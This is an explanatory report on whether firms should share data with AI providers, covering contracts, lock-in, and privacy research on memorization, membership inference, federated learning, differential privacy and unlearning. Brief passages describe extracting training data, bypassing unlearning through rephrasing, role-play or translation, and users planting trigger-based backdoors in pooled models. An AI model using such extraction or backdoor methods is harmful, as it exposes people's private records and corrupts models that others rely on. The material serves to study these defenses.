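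Their contract has two rules:

1. The firm with the most records receives everyone else's. This multiplies its accuracy by some factor g.
2. Every other firm receives just enough records to multiply its own accuracy by the same g.

The proof relies on market shares depending only on the ratios between the firms' accuracies. If every accuracy rises by the same factor, the ratios stay the same and no firm in the group loses customers to another. Each visitor is more likely to buy, so every firm's profit rises by the factor g. If the group has outside competitors, its members also win customers from them and gain more. The firms don't have to agree on r, because it doesn't affect how much data each one receives.

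The insurers can use this contract too, if they compete on accuracy. Suppose P(n) = 1 − 20/√n, which gives the larger insurer 80% accuracy and the smaller one 55.3%. With all 12,000 records, the larger insurer reaches 81.7%, an improvement by a factor g of 1.022. The smaller insurer needs only 112 extra records to improve by the same factor and reach 56.5%. Both insurers' profits rise by 2.2%. If the smaller insurer had started with 9,000 records, it would have received about 7,300 of the larger one's 10,000, and both profits would have risen by 6.9%.

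So the contract can get the larger insurer to take part, but when the firms are very unequal, it does so mainly by letting that insurer keep its data to itself. The smaller insurer's agent reaches 56.5% accuracy, compared with the 81.7% it could have reached with everything the two firms know. The firms also end up with different models, so the contract doesn't pool learning in the sense of training one shared model for everyone.

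Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm doesn't benefit from hiding some of its records and using them privately, as long as each extra record adds less accuracy than the one before. The largest firm receives everyone else's records as long as it still declares the most. If the larger insurer declares only 5,000 of its 10,000 claims, it receives no more records than before, but the smaller insurer's 2,000 claims are now a bigger improvement relative to the declared total. The factor g rises to 1.061, and the smaller insurer gets 340 records instead of the 112 it would have received if the larger insurer had declared everything.

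Colin-Mourre and colleagues estimated the possible gains using public data on bookings through the travel site Expedia. They divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms and trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels each customer had chosen. Under the contract, profits rose least, by 8%, with two firms of very unequal size and an easy version of the task, which counted a prediction as correct if the right group was among the model's top five. They rose most, by 68%, with several firms of similar size and a hard version that allowed only one guess. Hiding records raised a firm's profit by at most 0.04% if it did so alone, and by 1.4% if two firms did it at once.

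The test measured accuracy on real bookings but calculated profits with an assumed formula for market shares. All the bookings also came from one company, so the imaginary firms had the same kind of data. Real competitors may differ more, and nobody seems to have tried the contract with any. Still, the test makes it harder to argue that competition by itself rules out sharing, at least among firms of similar size.

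Competitors could also share trained models or predictions and keep their records private. In *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference*, Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2024) consider two lenders who each predict whether an applicant will repay. If both offer a loan, they split the profit or loss. If a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns, the more accurate lender only loses by sharing its predictions, because the other lender copies them and earns just as much. If the lenders are equally accurate, both gain from seeing each other's models and predictions.

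In intermediate cases, it can be best to exchange models but not predictions about individual applicants. The weaker lender may discover that its model mostly agrees with the stronger one's and stop offering loans, which spares it a share of the bad ones. Keeping records private doesn't remove the competitive problem, because a trained model or its predictions can also give away a firm's advantage.

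### When every customer gets the same model

In all these deals, a firm that refuses to share goes without its rivals' data. But when a provider trains one model on the pool and sells it to everyone, a firm that refuses can still benefit from its rivals' data. In the earlier example of 100 equal firms, pooling cut an avoidable error of 10% to 1% when β was 0.5. If those firms are insurers and one withholds its claims data, all 100 use a model with an avoidable error of 1.005%.

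*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) estimates β at about 0.08 on average for image recognition. At that value, an insurer that withheld its data would raise the avoidable error by less than 0.1 percent of its value. Almost any reason to hold back, such as the cost of a legal review or the fear that the provider will become a competitor, would outweigh that small loss. Each insurer can therefore free-ride on the others' data, but if all of them do, there is no pool.

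Federated learning lets organizations train one model on their combined data, usually without moving the raw records. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) model firms that each pay a fixed cost for every record they supply. A firm working alone keeps adding records until the next one would cost more than the improvement in accuracy is worth. The paper proves that if everyone receives the model trained on the whole pool, only the firm with the lowest cost supplies any data, and it supplies exactly as much as it would have collected for itself.

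On the accuracy curve from the last example, an insurer with n records gains 10/n^1.5 in accuracy from the next one, which is about 0.00001 at 10,000 records and 0.00011 at 2,000. If the larger insurer would stop collecting at 10,000 records on its own and the smaller one at 2,000, a record must cost the smaller insurer about 11 times as much. Once the larger insurer has put its 10,000 records in the pool, another record is worth far less to the smaller insurer than it costs, so the smaller one contributes nothing. Its accuracy still rises from 55.3% to 80%, while the larger insurer's stays at 80%.

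The free-riding argument fits deployment data less well than data that firms collect on purpose. Insurers have to settle claims anyway, so most of the records cost nothing extra to produce. The remaining expense or risk comes from sharing them, and Karimireddy and colleagues allow their cost per record to represent the risk to privacy. A customer that saw no risk or expense in sharing would have no reason to free-ride.

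Some of the most useful data take effort to produce, though. The claims handler who overruled the refusal to pay for the ruined ceiling had reasons that the agent could learn from, but writing them down takes time. An insurer that expects to benefit from other companies' explanations may not want to pay its own staff to write any.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving each firm a model whose accuracy depends on how much data the firm contributes. A firm that supplies no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that point, each extra record improves the firm's model by slightly more than enough to justify the cost of collecting it, until the firm qualifies for the model trained on all the firms' data. With at least three identical firms and a curve like the insurers', each would supply between 1.5 and 3 times as much as it would have collected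 alone. All of them would get the best model, because the threat of a worse one would be enough to make them contribute.

The scheme's drawback is that it leaves each firm exactly as well off as it was alone, because the gain in accuracy only just offsets the cost of the extra records. The benefit goes to the people who use the better product. A firm with even a slight additional worry about helping its rivals would then have reason to stay out. The provider would also need to know what records cost each firm, check that nobody was submitting fake ones, and be willing to sell some customers a deliberately worse model. Giving firms discounts in exchange for data is a simpler way to reward them.

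Unlike the firms in these theories, a provider can profit from all its customers' improvement at once. Tong and Manea treat the seller of the machines as passive, but they suggest that a forward-looking seller might charge less at first to get more machines into use and collect more data, then charge more for the better machines later. Customers who expected the later price increase might buy fewer machines early on, so the plan would work best if the seller could commit to its prices.

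The case for overcoming these obstacles is that many companies can use the same data without using it up. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Tonetti compare this to every car worker being able to use all the industry's machinery at the same time. When a company keeps its data to itself, other companies go without something that would have cost almost nothing to copy.

Jones and Tonetti argue that firms will nevertheless hold back, because selling data makes it more likely that a competitor will replace them. They built a model economy in which people benefit from better products but dislike losing privacy, and compared four arrangements:

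| Who controls the data | Share of a firm's data that other firms use | Well-being, compared with the best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who wants the best overall result | 56% | 100% |
| The people the data describe | 49% | 99.5% |
| The firms that collect the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 39.6% |

Measured by well-being, which here combines consumption and privacy, firms' reluctance to share is equivalent to losing about 7.5% of consumption. Jones and Tonetti offer these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for any real economy. The 13% depends heavily on their assumption that a firm selling all its data would add 20 percentage points to its yearly risk of replacement. If that risk were low enough, firms would share more than the planner wanted. Still, over a wide range of assumptions about privacy and replacement risk, giving people control of their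 data was either clearly better than leaving it to firms or almost as good.

That solution would only partly work for deployment data. A policyholder could sell both insurers the record of a ruined ceiling, including the photographs, the plumber's report and the amount paid. But the handler's reasons for overruling the agent would still belong to the insurer that handled the claim, and those reasons may be what would most help the other insurer's agent.

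## Why firms are wary of teaching their provider

The handler's reasons would be useful to the provider too, so even an insurer with no competitors might hesitate to write them down. The provider could build them into a standard claims service, and anyone could then rent skills that the insurer spent years developing. The provider could also use them to start handling claims or selling insurance itself. Or it could use them only in this insurer's agent and raise the price once the agent has become too good to give up.

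These fears apply to different kinds of knowledge. A method for spotting forged plumbers' invoices would work at any insurer, so the provider could resell it or use it in a business of its own. The larger insurer's unusual reading of its slow-leak exclusion would be of little use elsewhere, but an agent that has learned hundreds of such habits would be hard to replace. A firm can therefore be locked in even when its knowledge is too peculiar to resell.

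### Nadella's plan for separate loops

Microsoft's Satya Nadella has made the best-known case for caution. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that "the sovereignty of a firm" would become the year's most discussed topic in AI. According to Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he was referring to a firm's tacit knowledge, what its staff know from experience. He argued that a firm that can't put this knowledge into the weights of a model it controls is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere." He thought the location of the data center mattered least, because firms can encrypt their data and hold the keys. heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* notes that Microsoft is still subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities access data in some circumstances.

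His essay of June 14, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, turned this into a plan. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reprints much of it. Nadella wants every firm to own a learning loop around whatever model it rents. At the larger insurer, the loop might work like this:

1. The insurer sets aside a few hundred settled claims, including the ruined ceiling, as a private test of whether a model decides as its own experts would.
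2. It turns its other traces into practice tasks, on which a model attempts old claims and receives a score for each.
3. It trains a model on these tasks and stores written lessons where staff and agents can search them.
4. When a better general model comes out, the insurer runs its private test and switches if the new model does better.

Nadella judges success by whether a firm can replace the "generalist" model and keep the "company veteran" expertise built around it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, also from June, he described Microsoft's role as running one system on which each customer's models learn separately. He suggested that private tests may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates. They can also save money, as with an agent he mentioned for the food company Land O'Lakes, which achieved the same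 result with a model about a hundredth of the size.

The plan gives up most of what pooling would offer, because Nadella doesn't propose a way for firms to combine what their loops learn.

### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

On July 12, Nadella published a second essay, about what he calls the Reverse Information Paradox. The original paradox comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, and Ellison's *Nadella’s ‘Reverse Information Paradox’ Says Enterprises Pay for AI Twice* dates it to 1962. Suppose the larger insurer offers to sell its method for spotting forged invoices. A buyer can't tell what the method is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it has no need to pay. Know-how is therefore hard to sell even when both sides would gain.

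*Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks* (Raj, 2026) explains that a business that buys AI has to reveal its own know-how to make the product useful, so it gives the provider knowledge as well as money. Nadella thinks most of this knowledge escapes through "exhaust", his term for the prompts people write, the tools agents use and, above all, the corrections people make. Customers find out very little of what the provider keeps learning about them.

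The customer may be better described as an unintentional seller in Arrow's sense, because it hands over know-how during ordinary work before anyone has put a price on it. The usual defense of showing nothing until the buyer pays doesn't work well here, since an agent that never receives the handler's corrections will keep making the same mistakes.

Patents solve part of Arrow's problem by letting inventors disclose an idea without giving it away, and Nadella wants an equivalent for AI. He proposes a "trust boundary" around each firm's data, tests, memory and trained weights. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* reports that nothing, including the exhaust, would leave without the firm's consent. A trained module might also make know-how easier to sell. The insurer could let a buyer measure how many forged invoices the module catches, without handing over the file or explaining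 the method. But a buyer that ran enough tests could train its own model to imitate the results.

Nadella also objects that AI companies train on the public web but forbid customers from training models on their models' outputs. The companies have a safety reason for this as well as commercial ones, since a copied model may keep the original's dangerous abilities but lose its safeguards. This risk is a reason to restrict copying, but it doesn't justify learning from customers without paying them.

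### Microsoft's interest in the advice

Microsoft sells most of what Nadella tells firms to buy. Javaid Sofi, writing for ProMarket, explains the business logic as "commoditize your complement." A complement is something customers buy along with your product, as drivers buy fuel along with cars. If the complement gets cheaper, customers have more left to spend on what you sell. Microsoft once licensed its MS-DOS operating system to every computer maker that wanted it. Competition drove down the price of the machines, and the profits went to Microsoft.

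Nadella's plan would let a firm swap AI models but keep it on the cloud service where it stores its data and trains its models. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had revenue of more than $75 billion in fiscal 2025, while Sofi cites an estimate of $2 billion to $4 billion a year for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* says Microsoft's own models trail the competition. In March 2025, Nadella said models were becoming commodities. In The Decoder's view, his later warning makes most sense if that has happened more slowly than he hoped.

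Nadella's interests are mixed. Sofi puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion after OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, so Microsoft would also profit if OpenAI captured much of the value that he wants customers to keep.

Sofi concludes that the advice is sound but incomplete. A firm that can change models is less exposed to one provider's price increases, no matter who gives the advice. But a learning loop built from one cloud company's tools may be just as hard to move. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, fees for taking data out and software licensing kept customers with their existing cloud companies. The European Union's Data Act will ban such fees from January 2027.

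Microsoft's product also falls short of Nadella's own standard. He confirmed to Stratechery's interviewer that the deepest customization works only with Microsoft's models. An insurer that customized one of them would therefore own something it couldn't use with another company's models. Its private test and traces would be easier to take elsewhere, so they seem the safest parts of the plan to invest in.

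Nadella's argument about exhaust also depends on whether the provider trains on the customer's records. A contract can forbid this, which removes the most direct way for know-how to leave the firm, but the customer can't easily check whether the provider complies.

### Sharing with a provider that competes

If a provider is likely to enter a customer's market anyway, sharing nothing can be the customer's worst choice. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a model of a publisher and an AI platform that compete for the same readers. The publisher moves first and shares a fraction α of its material. The platform then chooses an additional amount x to buy from outside experts at a cost of c per unit. Its total, α + x, can't exceed 1.

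Each reader wants one particular item and goes to the publisher only if the platform doesn't have it. The publisher's share of readers is therefore

T = (1 − α)(1 − x)

The two factors are the chance that the publisher didn't share the item and the chance that the experts didn't supply it. If having all the readers is worth 1 to either side, the platform gains (1 − α) from each unit of expert material, because only the fraction 1 − α is new to it. It buys when this gain is greater than c, so the publisher can stop it from buying by sharing

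α = 1 − c

In Taitler and colleagues' example, the cost c of each unit of expert material is 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, each unit is worth 1 to the platform, which buys all the expert material, earns 0.68 after costs and leaves the publisher with no readers. If the publisher shares 68% of its own material, another unit from the experts is worth only 0.32, so the platform has no reason to buy any and the publisher keeps 32% of the readers.

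The publisher is even willing to pay the platform to take the material. At a price of 0.1 per unit, the publisher pays 0.068 in total and still earns 0.252, compared with zero if it shares nothing. The platform earns 0.748, also more than before.

How much the publisher should share depends on how cheaply the platform could get the same knowledge elsewhere. If no money changes hands for the publisher's material, the formulas give these results:

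| Cost of expert material (c) | Publisher shares | Platform buys from experts | Readers the publisher keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.32 | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the publisher would have to share 90% of its material to stop the platform from buying expert material, which would leave the publisher with 10% of the readers. The publisher does better by sharing half. The platform then fills its remaining space with expert material, half of which duplicates what the platform already has. This result assumes that the platform's total material is limited and that the platform must accept whatever the publisher offers. Neither assumption seems realistic for a large AI company.

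The other results depend on the platform being unable to choose expert material that fills its gaps. In an appendix, Taitler and colleagues vary the overlap between the publisher's material and the experts'. If there is no overlap, because the platform can commission exactly the items it lacks, each expert item is worth 1 however much the publisher has shared. Sharing then gives the publisher no protection, and it would do best to sell everything for slightly less than the experts charge.

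The table's last row is probably the most useful to the insurer. A provider can hire former claims handlers to explain how to deal with burst pipes, so the insurer gains little by keeping that knowledge secret. It is worth holding back knowledge that nobody outside the company could supply at a reasonable price. Taitler and colleagues consider only one firm, though, and if several insurers know the same thing, any of them could teach it to the provider.

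### Providers that entered their customers' markets

Programming tools are the clearest case. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was an early success at suggesting code, and Cursor then won over many programmers with its own editor. Both offered Anthropic's models to their users. Anthropic then released Claude Code, which competes with both, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits it with 54% of business spending on AI coding. In the Stratechery interview, Nadella attributed this success to Anthropic's model and its new approach, in which an agent carries out whole tasks. He didn't suggest that Anthropic had learned the business from its customers' records.

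Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly offered its models directly to the same businesses to which Microsoft was selling Copilot, which was built on those models. In August 2026, The Information reported that the design company Canva faced competition from an application made by its supplier, Anthropic. 龙玥 writes in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese account of that story, that Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey have begun training their own models in response.

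According to the same account, some investors have also warned software companies that Anthropic may keep its best technology for its own applications. Anthropic already limits its Fable model's performance on cybersecurity tasks for outside customers, and it doesn't have to apply such limits in its own products. However, Anthropic and OpenAI earn billions of dollars from selling access to their models, and cutting off competitors could lead to antitrust investigations.

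Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, considers the more specific danger that providers will absorb what their business customers know and then replace them. There seems to be no public case of a provider demonstrably doing this. In the known cases, providers entered markets with strong general models and their own staff's ideas, and a customer would have faced the same competition even if it had withheld all its data. Replacement through absorbed knowledge would also be hard to detect, because an outsider can't easily tell which records a model learned a particular skill from.

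Microsoft's customers have grounds for a similar complaint. In January 2026, Microsoft said it had given more of its scarce computing power to its own research and applications. Stratechery's interviewer asked how this looked to an Azure customer that was "competing against my supplier." Nadella answered that Microsoft would ensure capacity for long-standing Azure customers and was turning away some new AI companies to do so.

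### What happens to the price in the second year

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel observed that a programmer can switch from OpenAI's Codex to Claude Code partway through a project without losing anything significant. He argued that once models improve from session to session, changing providers will be like firing an employee with months of experience at the company and training a replacement from scratch. Providers could then charge "pretty hefty margins."

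Suppose an insurer needs a claims agent for two years, and two equally good providers can each run one for $60,000 a year. A new agent saves the insurer $100,000 a year, and one that has learned there for a year saves $130,000. If the insurer changes providers, it loses what the agent learned.

At the start of the second year, a competing provider offers a new agent at cost, which would leave the insurer $40,000 better off. The current provider only has to match that benefit, so it can charge $90,000 for an agent worth $130,000 to the insurer. The current provider therefore keeps the full value of the $30,000 improvement, even though it came from the insurer's own claims and corrections.

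Providers that expect this will compete for the insurer in the first year. Each would be willing to lose up to $30,000 that year, because it could earn the money back later.

| Arrangement | First-year price | Second-year price | Insurer's gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps the learning, after competing for the contract | $30,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Provider keeps the learning, with no early discount | $60,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 |
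| Insurer can take the learning to another provider | $60,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |

In the first row, lock-in alone costs the insurer nothing, because the early discount offsets the later loss. In the second row, where the insurer signed up without a competing offer or before anyone realized how much the agent would learn, it loses $30,000. Patel expects something like the discount to appear. He thinks providers may subsidize firms that allow training on their sessions, especially on difficult and valuable work, and may refuse their best models to firms that don't.

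Another problem with an early discount is that it gives the insurer no reason to teach the agent. Suppose the improvement happens only if claims handlers spend $10,000 worth of time explaining their corrections. The insurer knows that the second-year price will absorb the whole gain, so it has no reason to spend the $10,000, even after receiving the discount. A provider that foresaw this wouldn't offer one. If the insurer could take the learning with it, or if the contract fixed the second-year price in advance, it would spend the $10,000 and keep the $30,000 gain. Lock-in can therefore discourage the learning it depends on, except where the agent learns from ordinary work without extra effort.

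Evidence is mixed on how much lock-in already exists. PitchBook argues that a lead on AI tests loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that switching costs last because customers have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software and to comply with regulations. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), however, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential." The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for customers who had used up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms. The 50% increase in the example would be hard to sustain if most customers could still leave that easily. But these reports concern products that learn little from each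 customer, unlike those in Patel's prediction, which learn a great deal.

### What firms say and do

The only survey figure cited in this debate is weak evidence. The Next Web cites a 2024 survey in which roughly half of the chief data officers surveyed had paused or restricted Microsoft's Copilot, and attributes this to fear of giving away company knowledge. But Copilot searches a company's email, files and chats, so some officers may have worried more about employees seeing one another's documents. There seems to be no public survey that measures firms' concerns about resale, competition and price increases separately.

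Much of the other testimony comes from people with something to sell. In *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, Nolan (2026) quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, saying that business customers are privately "livid" with their AI suppliers. She notes that Palantir's main selling point is letting firms use any model without exposing their know-how. In *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, the investor Tom Chavez (2026) recalls begging media companies two decades ago not to hand over their digital advertising space, and says he now hears the same assurance that "we'll be fine."

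Firms' actions are probably better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* repeats a report that those companies have limited their use of advanced models to protect intellectual property. According to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*, Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from finance, biotechnology and energy companies, many of which are reluctant to trust them with it. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, finds more companies turning to models they can run themselves. Nolan reports that such models handled 29% of the traffic through the AI service of Vercel, a web infrastructure company, in July. That figure is partly explained by cost and by the fear of suddenly losing access, which grew after the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable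 5 models.

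## Leaks, poisoned data and legal limits in a shared model

Even a provider that never competed with its customers or raised its prices could leak one customer's information to another. Every customer can query the shared model, and its answers may include information learned from another customer's records. If the ceiling claim went into the pool, the model might repeat the policyholder's phone number word for word. It might predict the text of the claim so well that a tester could tell it was in the training data, which would reveal that the policyholder had made a claim. Or it might apply the larger insurer's reading of the slow-leak exclusion at the smaller insurer without copying a sentence from the file.

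### Text that comes back word for word

A language model learns to predict the next token, and memorizing the text is one way to predict it well. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in that data.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often contact details must be repeated in training data before a model reproduces them. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary examples, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times, and trained adapters for four small models on the combined data. They then gave each model the text that came just before an address or number and checked whether it completed the item. Gemma-2-2B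 reproduced 47% of the items repeated five times and 88% of those repeated ten times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost nothing at ten repetitions but 62% at fifty. In a test that used the same 50 items at every level of repetition, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from zero for a single appearance to 98% for fifty.

A policyholder's phone number could easily appear ten times in one claim file, on the form, the plumber's report and every letter. A provider can strip out phone numbers before training, but finding every sentence that identifies someone indirectly is harder. However, the test assumed an attacker who knew the exact words before the secret, which a stranger would rarely know.

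A provider can also reduce memorization by stopping training early enough. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, trained models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights on up to 5,000 examples. Word-for-word memorization rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, often before the models reached their best performance. A provider that trains until the model stops improving may therefore stop too late. The researchers got better results by stopping when partial copies became common, since these tended to appear before complete ones.

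Storing knowledge in a separate module doesn't by itself prevent copying of the training text. In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), a memory module continued passages from that text exactly in 49.7% of tests, compared with 42.4% for a model given ordinary further training on the same data.

### Detecting whether a record was used

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a document that the tester already has. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model at the points where the fine-tuned model's best guess for the next token is wrong. If the document was in the training data, fine-tuning will usually have made the correct token more likely even at these points. The test's score is the total increase in the correct tokens' probabilities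 at these points divided by the total decrease.

One study tested whether it was possible to tell which news passages a model had trained on. It used 10,000 passages from the training data and 10,000 others, and allowed the test to wrongly flag 1% of the second group. When training had changed all the weights of Llama-2, a model with seven billion weights, the test caught 99% of the passages used. When training had produced only an adapter, it caught 17.6%. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. Adapters give real protection against this test, but the amount varies. On another set of news articles, the test caught 46.7% of the passages used to train a Llama-2 adapter.

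Even a low rate of false alarms can make the results hard to use. If 100 of 10,000 claim letters were in the training data, a test with the 17.6% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would correctly flag about 18 letters and wrongly flag 99. Noor and colleagues also found that recognizing a record is different from extracting it. One membership test separated training records from unseen ones very well in several models, but it did little better than chance at predicting which secrets the models would output.

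A customer could use the same technique to check on its provider. An insurer that suspected the provider of training on its files could compare old claims letters it had uploaded with similar letters it hadn't. But the test requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which a provider can decline to supply. It also works much less well on the enormous datasets used to train base models, so a negative result wouldn't show that the provider hadn't trained on the files.

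### Facts about a whole business

A model can also reveal facts about a company's records as a whole. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, trained models on conversations between patients and doctors, with the share of female patients set at 30%, 50% or 70%. They gave each model a generic opening, had it generate 2,000 conversations and counted the female patients. This method's estimates were off by about one percentage point for Llama-3 trained on both sides of the conversation, and by 6 to 24 points when it was trained only on the doctors' replies.

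The generated conversations didn't have to match real ones, so a filter that blocks copied text wouldn't help. An attacker might learn what share of claims an insurer refuses, or that it mainly serves people on low incomes.

In a pool, such an estimate describes all the contributors together, which protects each firm if there are many of them but not if there are only two. Suppose the smaller insurer estimates that the policyholder was a landlord in 20% of the 12,000 pooled claims, and knows that the share among its own 2,000 is 10%. It can then work out that the share among the larger insurer's 10,000 claims is 22%.

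Earlier defenses changed the training data and required retraining. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) instead adjust a finished model so that its output reflects a chosen ratio. This could hide the share of landlords, but someone has to decide in advance which facts to hide.

### Keeping the records at home

Federated learning, which leaves the raw records with each customer, works in rounds:

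1. The provider sends the current shared model to every customer.
2. Each customer trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each customer sends back its updated weights, without the records.
4. The provider averages the updates into a new shared model and starts the next round.

This avoids creating a central store of everyone's claims that a thief could break into. But the shared model still learns from the text of those claims, so it can memorize it.

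Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, with four participants who trained Llama models on company emails for 60 rounds, using each email only once. Given the first 80% of an email, a model with eight billion weights reproduced the rest almost perfectly in about 1.5% of cases by the final rounds. That rate would amount to about 150 of the larger insurer's 10,000 claims. The researchers also checked the most successful 30% of the reconstructions by hand and found that the model had correctly recovered 44 of 118 personal details, such as names, dates and phone numbers.

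Unlike ordinary users, participants receive the model after every round and can compare successive versions. Guo and colleagues found that this access made the leaks worse. The smaller insurer could therefore learn more about its rival's records by joining a federated scheme than by renting the finished model.

Training adapters reduced the leaks, but the smaller models then learned little from the emails. This may also explain part of the protection that Ilić and colleagues found, since a model that learns less from its data can leak less of it.

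### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Its formal definition compares two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except for one record:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, which includes random noise, and S is any set of models it might produce. The inequality means no outcome can be much more likely with the record than without it. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely, and smaller values give stronger protection. The symbol δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000.

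Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can multiply someone's estimate of the odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε. Someone who was 1% sure beforehand could become at most 3% sure if ε is 1, 7% if it is 2, 60% if it is 5, and 97% if it is 8. The mathematical guarantee is therefore very weak at 8, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

The provider caps how far each example can shift the weights, then adds random noise to the sum of those shifts. In Noor and colleagues' tests, the cap alone was unreliable: it delayed leaks in two models but raised Gemma-3-1B's leak rate at fifty repetitions from 62% to 83%. With noise added at an ε of 5, none of the four models leaked any secrets, even after fifty repetitions. This result was better than the privacy guarantee required, because the guarantee covers one record and weakens with each additional record that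 contains the same secret.

The noise also made the models worse at their ordinary work:

| Model | Sorting news by topic, without and with privacy | Judging whether one sentence follows from another, without and with privacy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% and 77.8% | 78.8% and 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% and 83.3% | 86.5% and 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% and 74.7% | 74.6% and 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% and 47.8% | 54.1% and 32.4% |

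Guessing would get about a third of the sentence questions right, so VaultGemma did no better than chance. These are very small models, and the largest lost the least.

Private training also makes models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a model with six billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Most were a random sample, but the researchers chose 355 articles on science and AI because they were newer than the model's original training data. They then had the model write articles on those science and AI subjects and measured the share of its claims that were correct. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with ε at 8. The model had scored 32.9% before either kind of training, so the private version had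 apparently learned nothing about these topics.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small model, on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts.

This is a serious problem for pooling, because pooling helps most with rare cases. The noise would hide a kind of claim that appears only about ten times across the records of 100 insurers. A provider with far more data can use relatively less noise for the same ε, so the thresholds from GPT-2 won't carry over directly, but protecting privacy would still conflict with learning from rare cases.

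Neither differential privacy nor federated learning hides how a firm works. Suppose the larger insurer's method for spotting forged invoices affects 500 of its claims. Differential privacy can guarantee that no single claim affects the model much, but the model can still learn the method from the other 499. The provider could extend the guarantee to everything that one customer contributes. With 100 customers, the model would then learn what many of them have in common and almost nothing that only one of them knows. This would protect the method by keeping it out of the shared model, so the other 99 insurers would get no benefit from it.

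### Taking data out again

A provider has to apply these protections before or during training. Afterward, the only sure way to remove the ceiling claim is to repeat the training without it, as with a private fork. For a model that changes several times a day, the provider could have to redo months of updates from every customer when one of them leaves.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this by adjusting the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted material. As *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out, someone first has to identify that material and collect examples of it. This is easy enough for a phone number but much harder for whatever the model learned from the handler's correction, which is mixed with what it learned from thousands of other claims.

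Unlearning may also appear to work when it has not. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) shows that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when a user rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes similar failures in earlier research, including some where translating the question into another language was enough to reveal the information. An insurer that withdraws from a pool should therefore assume the current model will keep what it learned from that insurer's claims.

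### Bad data from one customer

Pooling also lets each customer affect everyone else's model. An insurer's staff can accidentally teach the model to repeat a mistake everywhere if they keep approving a wrongful refusal. Users can also corrupt the model deliberately. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel asks how a provider that combines what its model learns from different users could stop them from planting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model seems normal in most tests.

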